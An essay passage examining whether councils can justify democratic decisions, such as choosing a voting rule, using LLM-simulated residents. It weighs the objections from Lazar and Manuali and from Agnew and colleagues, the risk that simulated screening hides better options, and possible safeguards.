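A voting rule binds people who may dislike its results. Can a council justify choosing one by saying that simulated residents preferred it?

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, list six things that democracy does. It treats citizens as equals, authorizes those who govern and holds them to account, lets people take part in public life, reconciles competing interests, allows people to change one another's views, and draws on their combined knowledge. Lazar and Manuali argue that using language models to stand in for voters would undermine several of these, even if the models predicted votes well. Citizens can't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to software, and meeting opponents can't change their views if they never meet any. They also doubt that an "ersatz deliberation" among agents would bring out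 information that nobody had yet put into words, or produce new ideas as political leaders sometimes do.

Their most practical objection is that the losing side can't inspect the workings of a language model as it can those of a simple majority vote, or be sure that nobody has tampered with the model. Seeing how it lost a vote gives the losing side a reason to accept the result.

Agnew and colleagues (2024) object to replacing human participants with AI in research as well as in politics. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* reviews proposals to do this and concludes that they conflict with the values that participation is meant to serve: representation, inclusion and understanding. A simulation can also give a false impression of inclusion. If its disabled personas express outsiders' ideas of disability, as some models' personas did, a council may mistake a stereotype for the views of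 disabled residents.

Digital twins also raise a problem of consent. A resident might agree to an interview about local transport without agreeing to let a twin built from that interview help choose the town's voting rule. Asking permission for each use would help, but the resident would still have no say in the twin's answers.

Advocates can answer that a pilot doesn't make the actual decision. In the sandbox that Novelli and colleagues propose, for example, organizers would use simulated panels to compare designs for a real panel, and the real panel's members would still deliberate. Lazar and Manuali object mainly to models that represent voters in an actual decision, rather than to pilots. They welcome some uses of language models in informal public debate, as long as people still make the formal decisions.

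The answer works when a council can defend its choice without mentioning the personas. Suppose a simulation leads a council to consider the method of equal shares, and the council adopts it because it gives every resident equal spending power. Residents can examine and dispute that reason. If the council's only reason is that the personas were more satisfied, residents who lose out can examine only the simulation.

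The reply does not apply when the simulated result is the decision. Revel and Pénigaud mention a proposal by Mazeika and colleagues to simulate citizens' assemblies and align powerful AI systems with the assemblies' conclusions, so that simulated people would supply the values.

### How a pilot can shape the decision

A pilot can also influence a decision by determining which options real people see. Suppose a town simulates four procedures, keeps the best two and lets residents try both before choosing. The last column shows how satisfied residents would be with each procedure if they could try all four.

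| Procedure | Personas satisfied | Residents satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% |
| B | 65% | 55% |
| C | 60% | 50% |
| D | 30% | 45% |

The simulation eliminates A and D. Residents try B and C and prefer B, as the simulation predicted. The human trial seems to confirm the simulation and give the choice a democratic mandate. Residents would have liked A much better, but nobody finds out because they never tried it. AlpacaFarm took a similar risk with the two training methods it never tested on people.

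People already control which options reach the public. Revel and Pénigaud observe that the organizers of citizens' assemblies choose the experts and set the priorities, and that assemblies have struggled to redefine the questions they receive. Simulated screening might even widen the choice if it let a town consider 50 designs instead of the three its officials knew.

However, Lazar and Manuali, discussing models that summarize public comments, give two reasons to hold software to a higher standard than officials. Officials can answer for their mistakes, and different officials' biases tend to cancel out, while one model may repeat the same bias in a vast number of cases. The same applies to screening. If a hundred towns used the same model, all of them might wrongly discard procedure A, and none would try it and discover the mistake.

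A town can reduce the risk by publishing the rejected designs and letting residents restore any of them. It can also add one rejected design, chosen at random, to every human trial. In the example, design A would then have an even chance of reaching residents. A stricter policy would reject a design only for faults that people can verify themselves, such as a loophole that lets one member shut everyone else out, and not for low satisfaction among personas.

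These safeguards assume that people can change the procedure later. A town that picks the wrong voting rule can replace it before the next election. Yudkowsky wanted the same to be true of a powerful AI, so he rejected a starting process that served each person's volition separately and could never revise its own rules. But he admitted that different starting points might lead to different final results, each satisfactory by its own standard. If developers used simulated people to choose the starting point, an option discarded in the pilot might never be reconsidered.
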